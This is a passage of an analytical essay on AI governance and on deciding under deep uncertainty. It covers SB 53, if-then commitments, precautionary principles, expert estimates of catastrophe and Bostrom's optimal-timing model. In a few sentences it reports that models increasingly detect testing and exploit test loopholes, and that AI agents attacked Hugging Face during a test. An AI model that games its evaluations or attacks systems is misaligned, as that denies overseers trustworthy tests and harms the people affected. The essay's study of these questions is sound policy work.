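That is still not a strong case for the 2023 pause. Campaigners asked for at least six months, a twentieth of the shortest time Glenn thought a treaty would take. Starting early on institutions mattered more than pausing, and governments could have begun while the companies carried on. In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. If institutions are that slow, anyone who expected to need restraint in 2026 should have wanted to start building them well before then.

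Anthropic came close to saying so that month, when it wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. A government has that option only if it already has the legal power to make companies slow down and people who can check whether they have. The blogger who quoted the sentence in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) found it hard to take seriously, recalling that the same people had worried in 2019 about GPT-2, a feeble model by later standards. He also observed that a pause is convenient for a company whose billions in revenue would keep coming in. Neither objection is a reason to be without the option, though both are reasons to be careful about who gets to use it.

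The ozone treaties show that states can build an institution first and add the restraint later. The Vienna Convention, signed in March 1985, committed its members to research and to sharing information, and set out a procedure for adding binding rules, but it did not require cuts in the production of any chemical. Two months later British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in 1987 states used the procedure to agree on cuts in the Montreal Protocol. Ozone was an easier case than AI because only a few companies made most of the chemicals, substitutes were on the way, and no government expected the chemicals to decide a war. States also run some risk of building the wrong institution. Inspectors trained in 2023 to test chatbots, for example, would have needed to learn a lot more before they could test a large group of agents.

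### Triggers and expiry dates

Governments that build institutions early still need a way to decide when restraint begins. One option is a conditional rule, or "if-then" commitment, which takes effect when tests show that a model has a specified capability.

Rules triggered by a dangerous capability depend on tests to detect it, and those tests are the weak point. According to Bengio and colleagues, testing before release has become less reliable because models more often detect that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. A dangerous capability could therefore go undetected, and the rule would not take effect when people most needed it.

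A rule can allow for uncertain evidence by requiring safeguards whenever tests cannot rule out a danger. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices to develop biological weapons. The companies did not need proof that the models were dangerous. The drawback is that, as tests become less reliable, they will rule out less, and such a rule may end up requiring safeguards for every new model.

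Lawmakers can instead use a trigger that is easy to measure, such as the amount of computation used to train a model. A computation threshold is a rough guide to danger, and it goes out of date. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* includes an estimate that the efficiency of AI algorithms often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, after four years a developer could train an equally capable model with an eighth of the computation and fall well below the threshold. Casper and colleagues defend such thresholds for process rules, where the worst result is unnecessary paperwork for some company. For substantive rules, they also ask for careful cost-benefit analysis and criteria that regulators can adapt. But they think such thresholds may be the only workable measure until government agencies can evaluate AI systems well.

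Sunset clauses, which end a rule on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it, address the fear that a bad rule will be hard to repeal. They make sense for a rule based on a forecast, because the renewal debate forces lawmakers to compare the forecast with what happened. But because the date is fixed in advance, a limit on AI development could lapse just when people needed it, and companies that disliked it would only have to block its renewal. A legislature that often fails to agree tends to leave the default in place, so deciding whether a rule lapses or continues without a vote is a large part of the policy.

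The most prominent expiring rule proposed in American AI politics would restrain state regulators rather than companies. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. It would override state laws on AI model development for three years while a federal framework applied. The time limit makes a mistake easier to correct. But the override could prevent states from trying different rules during those years, and their experience would be some of the best evidence on whether to renew it. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), nobody had formally introduced the draft by early December.

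### California's disclosure law

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts how to regulate frontier AI. This led to a narrower law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). He signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026).

SB 53 mostly regulates process. A model counts as "frontier" if its developer used more than 10^26 computing operations to train it. The heaviest duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, which spares start-ups. According to MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, those developers must write detailed safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. The law targets catastrophes, which it defines roughly as incidents that injure 50 or more people or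 do $1 billion in damage.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) presents the law as a way out of the evidence dilemma. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, the state checks those disclosures, and lawmakers later use what it learns. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours free markets, also calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can (*Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws.

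California's ability to check compliance with SB 53 is doubtful. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law contains no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs better means of evaluating models and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The law also holds companies to their own promises, which gives them an incentive to promise little. In November 2026, Singer and colleagues still considered it an open question how detailed the safety frameworks must be.

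The law is not easy to update, either. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general revise its definitions. Under the final version, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the state's Department of Technology can only recommend changes, and only the legislature can make them. This gives elected politicians control over the threshold, but the threshold will probably lag behind the technology.

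California's legislators are already considering stronger measures. Newsweek reports that in December 2026 they introduced a bill that would have state-assigned evaluators oversee the largest developers and would let the state's emergency office suspend a model's training, use or release. Another bill would let the same office limit the computing power that companies devote to frontier research. Both bills propose substantive rules, less than a year after SB 53 took effect. Casper and colleagues had anticipated the objection that disclosure rules are a slippery slope. They argued that if disclosure leads to stricter rules, it will be because the information persuaded people. It is hard to tell whether that happened here. A lawyer whom Newsweek interviewed about the new mood cited the attack on Hugging Face, which people would have noticed without a disclosure law.

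## How should a catastrophe of unknown probability be weighed?

California legislators introduced a bill in December 2026 that would let state officials suspend the training of an AI model. The officials would still have to decide how much danger justifies a suspension. People have a standard way to make such decisions when they know how likely a disaster is. Nobody knows the probability for AGI, and philosophers, economists and lawyers disagree about how to decide without it.

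### A worked example

The standard method compares the expected value of each choice, which is the average of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a government can allow a project that gains society 5 units if all goes well and loses 95 in a catastrophe. The figures are invented, and the units could be money, lives or anything else people are willing to add up. If p is the probability of catastrophe, allowing the project is worth 5(1 − p) − 95p = 5 − 100p. Refusing is worth 0, so allowing it has the higher expected value only if p is below 5%.

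Now suppose the government thinks p is equally likely to be 1% or 10%. The average is 5.5%, so proceeding is worth −0.5 and refusing, which is worth 0, looks slightly better. But suppose researchers can first find out p, at a cost of 1. If they report 1%, the government proceeds, which is worth 4. If they report 10%, it refuses and gets 0. The average is 2, or 1 after paying the researchers.

| Choice | Value if p is 1% | Value if p is 10% | Average | Worst possible outcome |
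|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed now | +4 | −5 | −0.5 | −95 |
| Never proceed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pay 1 to learn p, then choose | +3 | −1 | +1 | −96 |
| Pay 1, learn nothing, then refuse | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Learning first is best because the government can still refuse once it knows p. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when some options are irreversible and people may learn more later, the reversible options deserve extra weight, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains. Here the chance to learn p is worth 2, so the government should give up at most 2 to get it. The argument uses only averages, so it applies even to someone with no special dread of catastrophe.

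Waiting is worthwhile only if the government learns something from it. If the researchers learn nothing, the government has spent 1, still faces an average risk of 5.5%, and refuses, so it would have done better to refuse at the start. A study that is sometimes wrong is worth doing only if it gives the right value of p more than about 78% of the time. That may be hard to achieve for AI, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them.

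Waiting can also change p. If engineers used the time to cut the average risk from 5.5% to 3%, proceeding afterwards would be worth +2, or +1 if the delay caused a loss of 1, even if nobody learned more about which value of p was right. If a more reckless developer used the time to catch up, the risk might rise instead.

A critic could object to the assumption that 1% and 10% are equally likely. Some theorists recommend treating possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *‘We simply do not know’*, calls this essentially arbitrary, because there is no reason to think them equally likely either. He is right, but paying to learn p remains the best choice as long as the chance that p is 10% lies between 20% and 75%.

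A range is sometimes enough to decide. If everyone agreed that p was between 6% and 30%, the government could refuse without choosing a number, because the whole range is above 5%. Sunstein gives the example of a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion. Regulators should adopt it even if they have no idea where in that range the benefits will fall.

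### Choosing without probabilities

Many people think that not even a range of probabilities can be given for an AGI catastrophe. When the possible outcomes have no agreed probabilities, the situation is called deep uncertainty. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight similarly distinguished risks that people can measure from uncertainties that they cannot. The philosopher Jon Elster gave the example of a political scientist who is persuaded to name a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000. Elster doubted that anyone would act on the number.

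Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. He thought we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, because their choices reveal one. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers. That doesn't show that the dogs have good evidence for those probabilities. An official who approves an AI project has likewise acted as if the probability of catastrophe were low enough, whether or not she had any grounds for thinking so.

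The best-known rule for choosing without probabilities is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example, a government that follows maximin refuses, because the worst outcome of refusing is 0. It also has no reason to pay for the study, because a government that learned that p was 1% might proceed, still suffer the catastrophe, and lose 96 instead of 95. This is odd, since finding out whether a disaster is likely seems like the first thing a cautious person would do.

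Economists have long objected that only someone with infinite risk aversion would follow maximin, giving up an almost certain fortune to avoid a one-in-a-million disaster. Sunstein thinks this objection fails because "one in a million" is a probability, and maximin is for people who don't know the probabilities. He raises another objection that is harder to answer. Suppose a society faces a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with some lesser but still very bad hazards, a few of which are 90% likely. If it spends its money on removing the catastrophes first, it may have none left for the hazards that will probably happen.

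*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates two reasons for attending to the worst case. People may lack precise probabilities and so decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable, or they may give worse outcomes more weight whatever the probabilities are. The difference matters for anyone who wants to wait for more evidence. If researchers show that p is 4%, a government that refused the project only because it did not know p should go ahead, but one that cannot tolerate a 4% chance of disaster should still refuse, even though the expected value is +1.

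### Jonas and the precautionary principle

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave worst-case thinking a moral basis in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979. *Hans Jonas’s Noble ‘Heuristics of Fear’* (Dinneen, 2014) sets out his reasoning. Jonas argued that modern technology puts so much at stake that people's ability to predict its effects is inadequate. He therefore proposed to "give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss". He took it as an axiom that nobody may ever gamble with the existence of humanity as a whole, or with what makes it human. He also thought that because people easily fear their own deaths but feel little for distant generations, they have a duty to imagine what might happen to those generations and to let it frighten them.

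In *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, Bertrand Guillaume (2019) points out that Jonas's position is more radical than the precautionary principle, which people often credit to him. For Jonas, the possibility of the worst outcome is enough reason to refuse a project. Regulators who apply the precautionary principle treat their measures as provisional and adjust them as scientists learn more, whereas Jonas thought the uncertainty would never go away. If the catastrophe in the example were human extinction, he would refuse the project at a 1% probability as firmly as at 10%.

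Jonas's axiom works only if some option doesn't risk humanity's existence. Suppose AGI could stop a pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone, or that if one country refuses to build AGI, a more careless one will. Every option then risks humanity's existence, so the axiom rules them all out. To choose between them, Jonas would have to ask which danger was more likely, a question he wanted to avoid relying on.

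The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require protection against serious harm before anyone has proved the harm likely. In a weaker version, the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed only that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. A stronger version, declared by a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998, requires people to take precautions even before science has fully established cause and effect, and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

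Some versions of the precautionary principle concern what to believe or how to decide, rather than which option to choose. For instance, a regulator might prefer false alarms to missed dangers when she interprets a study, or might have to compare a full list of alternatives before she approves anything. The difficulty here is what to do when precautions are dangerous too, which is a separate question from how much proof lawmakers should require before they make rules.

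### Can precaution forbid everything?

Sunstein (2003) argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all". If officials must prevent every possible risk to health or the environment, they may not permit a new technology, because it might do harm. But they may not ban it either, because a ban might also do harm, for example by keeping a useful medicine from patients. Doing nothing is also risky, so the strong principle, applied consistently, rules out every option.

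Sunstein thought people overlook this because they notice only some of the risks. They feel a loss more keenly than a missed gain of the same size, and they tend to assume that nature is benign and machines are dangerous. Both habits could distort a debate about AGI. People can picture a machine killing them, but a patient who dies in 2035 will never know that a faster project would have produced a cure in 2033.

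One reply from defenders of precaution is to ignore far-fetched harms. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher of science Daniel Steel finds this insufficient, because the conflict returns whenever both the technology and the precaution could plausibly do serious harm. Another reply is that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Steel says this doesn't help a regulator, because imposing a regulation is itself an action, and the government would be responsible for any harm the regulation did.

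The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offered a more careful reply in 2006. He limited precaution to cases that meet four conditions, three of which he took from John Rawls's work on justice:

1. Nobody has reliable probabilities.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options they reject could have unacceptable outcomes.
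4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

When all four hold, Gardiner recommends maximin. In his example, we choose between two offers without knowing the odds. With the first, we either get $100 or get shot. With the second, we get either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most of us would take the second, because another $50 is not worth the chance of being shot. Sunstein's paralysis cannot arise here, since the worst result of being careful is a slap on the wrist.

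Steel objects that Gardiner avoids paralysis by choosing cases that are too easy. Other decision rules give the same answer in them, so those cases don't show which rule to follow when caution means giving up a large gain. Under the minimax regret rule, people choose the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best they could have done. In the worked example, the government could miss a gain of 5 by refusing or suffer an avoidable loss of 95 by proceeding, so both minimax regret and maximin favour refusing. If the possible gain rises from 5 to 100, refusing could fall short by 100 and proceeding by only 95, so minimax regret favours proceeding while maximin still favours refusing.

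A permanent ban on AGI probably fails Gardiner's second condition, because someone who believes, as Amodei does, that AI could cure most major diseases within a decade cares a great deal about the gains that would be lost. Measures that sacrifice less, such as embedded evaluators, do better on that condition, but they cannot guarantee that catastrophe is avoided, and maximin ranks options only by their worst outcomes. The measures that come closest to a guarantee also sacrifice the most. Gardiner's principle is therefore sound but applies to little of what people disagree about.

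### Steel's test of proportionality

Steel's own version has three parts. First, uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction in the face of a serious threat. Next comes a rule with three blanks to fill in: how bad the harm must be, how much people must know about it, and what precaution to take. Finally, the precaution must be proportionate to the threat. Steel divides proportionality into two tests:

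- **Consistency.** The rule that justifies a precaution must not also condemn it.
- **Efficiency.** Among the precautions that pass the consistency test, people should prefer the less costly ones.

The rule "ban anything that might possibly cause a catastrophe" would prohibit both AGI and a ban on AGI, because a ban might leave people defenceless against some future plague. The rule therefore fails the consistency test and can't justify the ban. A narrower rule might be "restrict any activity that has a scientifically plausible way of causing human extinction". Many researchers think building superintelligence meets that description. A two-year slowdown probably doesn't, unless it helps a reckless rival to build superintelligence first. In that case, supporters of the rule would need a different precaution, such as a slowdown that also binds the rival. If evaluators inside the companies could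 reduce the danger to the same level at lower cost, they would be preferable to the slowdown under the efficiency test.

This answers Sunstein's charge that precaution must forbid everything. But a critical review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews observed that much depends on what counts as a "catastrophe". Steel treats severe climate change as a catastrophe because millions could suffer, but not the cost of an effective carbon tax, which he puts at 1–3.5% of world output by 2050. The reviewer accepted both judgements but asked how to compare a catastrophe for health with one for the economy.

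The comparison is harder for AGI. *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle* (Hopster 2021) quotes the philosopher Lauren Hartzell-Nichols's definition of a catastrophe as any outcome "in which millions of people could suffer severely". A long delay to medical progress could meet this definition, so a rule that used it might forbid both building AGI and waiting. To justify delay by Steel's method, one has to define the harm more narrowly, perhaps as extinction or a permanent loss of control. This is reasonable because humanity can recover from a delay but not from extinction. However, the narrower definition gives less weight to the deaths that occur during the delay, which are also irreversible.

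Steel also argues from history that governments have often responded too slowly to dangers such as asbestos. When he examined supposed cases of excessive caution, he found that many involved no regulation, and that the rest mostly involved mild measures that were easy to reverse, such as a warning label on products containing saccharin. This is good evidence of a bias towards delay in ordinary regulation, although the record leaves out inventions that nobody pursued. A long halt to AGI would also be a much larger intervention than a warning label.

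By 2024, Sunstein had moved closer to his opponents. He still thinks maximin is usually a mistake when it means giving up large gains, and he notes that the once-standard examples of where to apply it, genetically modified crops and nuclear power, now look badly out of date. But he concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability if it would be imprudent to wait and learn, and he includes AI among his examples.

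### What do experts think the probability is?

Published estimates fall on both sides of the 5% threshold in the worked example. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) collects several. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that AI able to outperform people at every task would have an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction. That year Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and Amodei has put it at 10–25%. Scher and colleagues work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, so they had a reason to choose high figures.

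Other forecasters have been far less worried. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests, gave 0.38%. The participants debated each other for months, but few changed their minds. All of these forecasts, except perhaps Amodei's, are from 2023 or earlier. That was well before AI agents attacked Hugging Face, so the forecasts are a poor guide to what the same people would say now.

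Averaging the estimates helps when people make independent mistakes about the same question, because some of the mistakes cancel out. Neither condition holds very well here, since extinction by 2100 is a different event from an "extremely bad" outcome at any date, and AI researchers read the same papers and often work for the same few companies. There are also no past human extinctions against which to check their accuracy. John Maynard Keynes listed relying on the average opinion among the ways people cope with not knowing the future, and he thought it liable to collapse.

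The method of averaging experts' estimates can also decide the policy. Suppose one expert says 1% and another says 10%. The ordinary average is 5.5%, so the government in the example should refuse. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 3.2%, so the government should proceed. The ordinary average makes sense for someone who thinks one expert is right but cannot tell which. If each expert has seen different evidence, the right answer might not lie between their estimates.

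More importantly, an average hides the disagreement. If p were known to be 5.5%, there would be nothing to learn, and the government should refuse. If p is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, the average is the same, but paying for research is the best option. A government that asks experts for a single figure loses the information it needs to decide whether waiting is worthwhile. It would do better to ask why the experts disagree and whether any test would change their minds.

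### The charge of fanaticism

When the stakes are very large, weighing options by expected value lets tiny probabilities decide the choice. If a catastrophe would do a million times as much harm as a project would do good, any chance of it above one in a million is enough to reject the project. Anyone who can describe a large enough disaster could then control policy with almost no evidence that it will happen. Philosophers call this fanaticism. The same reasoning can favour AGI, because a tiny chance that it will save humanity from extinction could justify building it in a hurry.

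Most defenders of precaution avoid fanaticism by setting a minimum standard of plausibility. Hopster accepts that a greater catastrophe justifies action on weaker evidence, but only once there are good grounds for taking the threat seriously. The fear that 5G phone masts will ruin people's health does not meet this standard, however terrible the imagined illness. He admits that the boundary is vague but thinks there are clear cases on either side.

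A cut-off can fail because people can divide a large risk into small ones. If each of 10,000 training runs had an independent 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, a regulator who looked at them one at a time might ignore every one. Together they would carry a risk of nearly 10%, so any cut-off has to apply to the whole practice.

The charge of fanaticism is much weaker if the probability of catastrophe is several per cent. At 10%, refusing a project has the higher expected value once the possible loss is more than 9 times the gain. At 5%, the loss must be more than 19 times the gain, and at one in a million, almost a million times. Someone who accepts an estimate of 5% can therefore worry about AGI without counting trillions of future people or treating extinction as infinitely bad. People commonly take precautions against smaller dangers. Scher and colleagues cite the nuclear industry,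 where governments demand strict safeguards against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

The argument still holds under considerable doubt about the estimates of several per cent. Suppose a sceptic who considers them guesswork thinks there is only one chance in ten that 5% is right, and otherwise takes the risk to be zero. Her overall estimate is then 0.5%, and the expected loss exceeds the expected gain if the catastrophe would be more than 199 times as bad as the gain would be good. Human extinction could plausibly be that bad even if only people alive today count. The argument becomes fanatical again, relying on a tiny chance of an enormous loss, only if she is nearly certain that the experts are wrong.

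Fanaticism is a more serious worry about individual policies, because few of them would remove the whole risk. Suppose an inspection rule costs $10 million and lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in a million. It pays for itself if the catastrophe would do more than $10 trillion of damage, roughly a tenth of what the world produces in a year. Supporting the rule at those stakes would not be fanatical. But nobody can measure a change of one in a million in the risk from AGI, so an official who wanted the rule and a company that opposed it could each easily find an estimate to support their position.

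## What does delay cost people alive today?

People will keep dying if a government decides against building AGI. About 170,000 die every day, mostly of disease and old age, which adds up to about 62 million over a year's delay. Nobody knows how many of those deaths AGI would have prevented. New medicines must go through trials and then take years to reach most patients, so even an AGI that excelled at medical research would save few of the people who were going to die in its first year.

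Nick Bostrom spent much of his career warning that AI might cause human extinction. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he tries to calculate how long people should wait for superintelligence. He concludes that people alive today should often accept a high risk of catastrophe to get it soon, if all that matters is how long and how well they live.

### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Bostrom compares developing AGI to a bypass operation for a patient with severe heart disease. He prefers this to the comparison some opponents of AGI make with Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for no good reason. The operation might kill the patient today. Without it, her risk of dying on any particular day is small, but it accumulates. Her best choice depends on how dangerous the operation is, how much life she would gain, and whether a better surgeon will be available next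 year.

This comparison relies on a person-affecting view, on which outcomes matter only through their effects on particular people, in this case those alive now. Bostrom adopts this view for the paper and leaves the impersonal view, which also counts the lives of people who may never exist, for later work. On the person-affecting view, extinction is terrible because it would cut short eight billion lives, but the loss of everyone who might have lived afterwards doesn't make it worse. The comparison with surgery makes it easy to forget that nobody would be left to carry on after a failed launch of superintelligence, as other people do when a patient dies.

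### Where the 97% comes from

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, he estimates that the average person has another 40 years to live, because global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07% a year. People would still die in accidents, but on average they would live about 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400, more years.

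Let x be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching then gives the average person an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years of life. If x is below about 97%, this is more than the 40 years they can expect without launching. At a 97% chance of immediate death, for example, the expected value is 42 years.

The highest worthwhile risk is this large almost entirely because of the 1,400-year figure. If a successful launch gave people 60 years instead, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the highest worthwhile risk would fall to about 33%. If it gave them 41 years, the limit would be 2.4%.

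The general condition allows for a change in the quality of life as well as its length. Someone with a constant yearly death rate of m can expect to live another 1/m years. Let m0 and m1 be the death rates before and after a successful launch, and let q0 and q1 be the value of a year of life before and after. Launching is better if (1 − x) × q1/m1 is greater than q0/m0, which rearranges to:

x < 1 − (q0·m1)/(q1·m0)

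If life after AGI is twice as good as life now, the limit in the 60-year case rises from 33% to 67%. In the 1,400-year case, it rises only slightly because it was already high.

### How long should people wait?

People can also launch later, once researchers have made the technology safer. Bostrom supposes that safety research removes a fixed proportion of the remaining risk each year. If the risk starts at p0 and falls continuously at rate r, the delay that maximises life expectancy is:

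t* = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

An example shows the reasoning behind the formula. Suppose the risk is 20% and research removes a tenth of it each year. Waiting another year lowers the risk by two percentage points. But about 2.5% of people die during that year, and each of them loses an 80% chance of a very long life, which is an average loss of two percentage points across the population. The gain and the loss cancel, so people should launch at around this level of risk. The exact figure is just under 19%, whatever the risk was at the start.

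| Share of risk removed each year | Launch once the risk has fallen to | Delay if it starts at 20% | Delay if it starts at 50% | Delay if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

When research is fast, the work is soon done, so people need not wait long. When it is very slow, waiting achieves little, so they may as well launch while they are alive to benefit. Someone who cares only about life expectancy could therefore launch at once, even with a 50% chance of killing everybody.

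Bostrom then adds several refinements. Take the case in which the risk starts at 50% and research removes 10% of it a year, so that the best delay is about nine years. The appendix to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* shows how the answer changes:

- **Discounting.** If people value each later year 3% less than the one before, the delay rises to 11.3 years, because distant centuries of life now count for less.
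- **Better lives.** If life after AGI is also twice as good, the delay falls to 6.7 years. Impatience now favours an earlier launch, since impatient people want the better life sooner.
- **Risk aversion.** If people also value an extra year less when they already expect a long life, the delay rises again, to 8.4 years.

In this case the refinements move the date by a few years. They matter much more when safety research is slow. If the risk starts at 50% and research removes only 1% of it a year, a 3% discount rate raises the best delay from zero to 29 years.

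### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research may speed up once AGI exists, because researchers can learn some things only from the system itself. Bostrom expects a burst of progress lasting from weeks to about a year, until the easier problems run out. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years before deploying it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Tests can improve this plan by letting people deploy the system earlier if it keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing.

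Amodei also thinks extra time is worth more now that researchers have capable models to study, but he wants companies to slow down before they reach AGI. Who is right depends partly on whether a powerful system is safe while people are still testing it. In Bostrom's models, AI kills people only at launch, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test. Bostrom acknowledges that there may be no single moment of launch, and that systems close to AGI could make the world more dangerous during a pause. He treats the second point as a reason to keep the pause short, but it is also a reason to approach AGI more slowly.

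A long pause near the end of development may not be possible. Bostrom puts the leading developer's advantage at a few months, so a company that pauses for longer would lose its lead. Governments could impose a longer pause, but he lists many ways it could go wrong. For example, work might move into secret military programmes, or chips might keep improving during the pause, making progress explosive when it ends.

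Better medicine would make delay less deadly. Bostrom reckons that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years without AGI, waiting 50 years would carry less risk of death than waiting ten years does now. Several readers complained that he treats this possibility as a side case. The complaint seems fair, because specialised AI might help produce such medicine, letting people live longer without the risk of launching a superintelligence.

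### Does everyone get the 1,400 years?

Bostrom accepts that the best launch date differs from person to person. Someone who is 85, ill, or poor has less to lose and cannot wait as long, so she should generally want an earlier launch than a healthy 25-year-old in a rich country. Many moral theories give extra weight to benefits for the worst-off, and he argues that this makes the best date earlier.

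That argument assumes that the worst-off would get the treatment. Suppose instead that a successful launch gives 1,400 years to a tenth of the population and leaves everyone else with 40. The average is then 176 years, so launching raises average life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction is below 77%. But a higher average doesn't make the gamble good for everyone who has to take it. Nine people in ten would be risking their lives for no extra years, and the poor would probably be among them.

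The models also treat death as the worst possible outcome. Some readers pointed out that a superintelligence, or a few people who controlled one, might keep others alive in conditions worse than death. If such outcomes are at all likely, the acceptable risk is lower than the formula gives.

Another reader bases an objection on a footnote in which Bostrom says that x can stand for the share of humanity expected to die. If so, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people and gives the rest 1,400 years of life. Most of us would find that plan monstrous. Anyone who cares even a little about later generations should think the original gamble is worse, because the plan leaves survivors who could have children.

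Bostrom replied that his simple model shows only that life expectancy rises at any risk below 97%, given its assumptions, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting a technology proceed, even when the expected numbers are the same. Both replies are reasonable. But if the model omits whatever makes the lottery wrong, it may also omit part of what makes proceeding with such a risky technology wrong, and refining the discount rate will not correct that omission.

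### What about people who are not yet born?

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström makes the most forceful attack on the paper in *Full speed ahead!* He admires much of Bostrom's earlier work and, at 58, is old enough to gain from an early launch. He objects that Bostrom considers only people alive now, and counts their well-being while mostly ignoring what they want. Häggström suggests that if you asked the average person what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 she would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, she would think the question was crazy and wouldn't accept even 1%, let alone 95%.

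People alive today want things that life-years don't measure. Many want their grandchildren to have children, or want the world to go on. Bostrom suggests that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because grandparents might accept a later launch for the sake of the young and the young might accept an earlier one for the sake of their grandparents. His argument covers only relatives who are already alive. Extinction would also frustrate the preference of a living person who wants humanity to outlast her, so even someone who cares only about existing people has a reason to take that preference into account.

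The strength of such preferences is less clear. Governments spend far more on current citizens than on distant generations, as Bostrom pointed out in reply to other critics. But they also build stores meant to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years, which would make little sense if nobody cared about the people who will live near them.

Even mild concern for future generations makes the best delay much longer. One of Bostrom's readers suggested supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If the risk starts at 50% and research removes 10% of what remains each year, they would wait almost 20 years instead of nine, and the chance of extinction at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%. The delay grows this much because, near the date that is best for people alive today, they lose little by waiting longer, while the risk keeps falling.

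The impersonal view supports a longer delay. Suppose the future after a safe launch could contain so many lives that only the chance of reaching it matters. Waiting is then worthwhile as long as each year of delay lowers the AI risk by more than the chance that something else destroys humanity that year. If that chance is 0.1% a year, an invented figure, the best delay in the same example is 38 years, and the AI risk at launch is just under 1%. At today's death rate, about three fifths of the people now alive would die before the launch.

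Häggström also accuses Bostrom of preparing a line of retreat. He says readers will conclude that humanity should hurry, and if anyone objects, Bostrom can say that he was only working out what one moral view implies. The accusation has some merit. Bostrom states plainly that his analysis does not support any particular policy, and he has said elsewhere that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. But the paper opens with the claim that developing superintelligence "is not like playing Russian roulette", without adding that this depends on whose lives count. Häggström's other complaint, that Bostrom never mentions consent, is about who may take the gamble rather than whether it is worth taking.

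### How much risk is wealth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of extinction people should accept if AGI made them rich without making them live much longer. He found that the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra money stops making people better off.

Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of killing everyone each year. Jones values a year of American life at about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption. This ratio rises as people get richer, and they should stop using the AI when it reaches ten, because a 1% chance of death then cancels out the benefit of 10% growth. If utility is logarithmic, as economists often assume, each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, and consumption has to rise about 55-fold before the ratio reaches ten. That takes 40 years, over which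 the cumulative chance of extinction is 33%.

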